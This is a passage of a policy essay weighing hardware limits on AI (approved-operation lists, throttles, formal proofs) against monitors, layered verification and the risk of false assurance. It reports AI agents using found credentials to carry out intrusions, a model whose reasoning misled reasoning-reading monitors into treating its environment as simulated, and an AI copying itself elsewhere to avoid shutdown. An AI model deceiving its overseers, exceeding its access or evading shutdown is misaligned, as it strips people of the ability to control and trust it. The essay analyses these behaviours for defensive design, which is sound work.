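Automated reviewers can be misled too. After its incidents, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the most serious case, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Other monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An issuer should judge a proposed change by what it would permit, and give little weight to the AI system's explanation.

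The risk of a mistaken approval also grows with the number of decisions. Suppose an issuer has a 0.1% chance of wrongly approving something dangerous at each decision. A list of instructions that needs five revisions in five years has about a 0.5% chance of at least one such mistake. A list of kernels that needs one approval a day has about an 84% chance over the same period, because it requires 1,826 decisions. A hard-wired list needs no later approvals, so anyone who wants to deceive the people who write it has to do so before manufacture.

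### Better proofs and better attacks

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. He predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for uses in safety. AI has since gone well beyond that level and solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the labour that made projects like seL4 so expensive is becoming a much smaller obstacle.

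Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected much less help with modelling the physical world and specifying harm, which he considered the larger problems. Progress in mathematics does not settle that disagreement. An AI system might propose a better specification, but no proof checker can confirm that it captures what people want.

AI has also helped attackers. OpenAI now says that its models, without sufficient safeguards, can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and it expects many other models, including openly available ones, to have similar abilities soon. AI has found weaknesses in widely used cryptography that could affect the signatures protecting a list.

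The designers of a fixed list can search for flaws with the best AI available before manufacture, but attackers can use better AI every year that the chip remains in service. The designers can't repair a flaw in the permanent circuit. If the model of the hardware is accurate, a complete proof removes this disadvantage for the part it covers, because that part has no flaw to find. Ordinary testing doesn't remove the disadvantage because, as Omohundro pointed out, an adversary looks for the rare cases that tests miss.

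Better AI probably helps defenders most with small circuits that they can prove correct, and attackers most with everything around those circuits, including drivers, keys and the people who approve changes. This favours a very simple list that rarely changes, but such a list is also the least able to distinguish harmful work from harmless work.

### A barrier, a layer or a false assurance

Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to treating hardware as a sufficient barrier, although they want proofs for software and institutions too. The best evidence for a barrier comes from narrow limits, such as a missing circuit or a single model built into a chip's wiring. The evidence against a sufficient barrier is that no one has yet met all four requirements for a general AI system. One of these is that all relevant computing pass through the filter, which it clearly does not today.

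Baker and colleagues treat security features in chips as one of six layers for checking compliance with an international agreement. The other five are devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle detect violations without the others. The technical layers can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, while the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. Those methods are designed to catch governments and companies, though, and a whistleblower who can report a secret project may know nothing about what an AI system is doing on an approved one.

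A layer can be useful even if someone eventually gets past it. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish opponents who will spend little on an attack, those who will spend a lot but want to avoid discovery, and those who don't mind discovery. A limit that takes effort to break and leaves evidence can deter the first two groups. For verifying agreements, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough that nobody can tamper with many devices undetected. An AI system that its owner can switch off might also try to avoid discovery at first, but it would have less reason to once it had copied itself elsewhere.

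The OpenAI incident gives a rough idea of how much a delay might help. The agents took about three days, from 10 to 13 July, to get from finding the Hugging Face credentials to a large intrusion. OpenAI's alert about suspicious activity came only on 19 July. Chips running at a fifth of their normal speed might have stretched those three days to 15, past the date of the alert. But the agents' own activity triggered the alert, so slower agents might also have triggered it later. OpenAI would also have needed a reason to slow the chips before it knew about the attack, so hardware that delays an attack is useful mainly to an owner who is already watching closely.

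Critics can reply that a visible barrier makes people less careful, and Anthropic's incidents are good evidence for this. The company ran its models without the usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability, which it acknowledges is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. It assumed that the containment worked, so a mistake in the network settings removed the main protection. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by its July report had noticed the intrusions on its own.

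A partly effective list could make matters worse if it leads the owner to use a dangerous system more. Suppose each use has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident, and a list reduces the chance to 5%. If the owner then feels safe enough to run the system three times instead of once, the expected number of incidents rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

Present evidence best supports using hardware limits as one layer of protection among several, but this case is stronger for throttles, expiring licences and lists of approved models than for lists of operations. An operation list adds protection when an owner wants to keep a particular function off even after an AI system has taken over the host. It gives false assurance if the owner drops network isolation or live monitoring because of it, since those controls address the kind of harm that AI agents caused in 2026.
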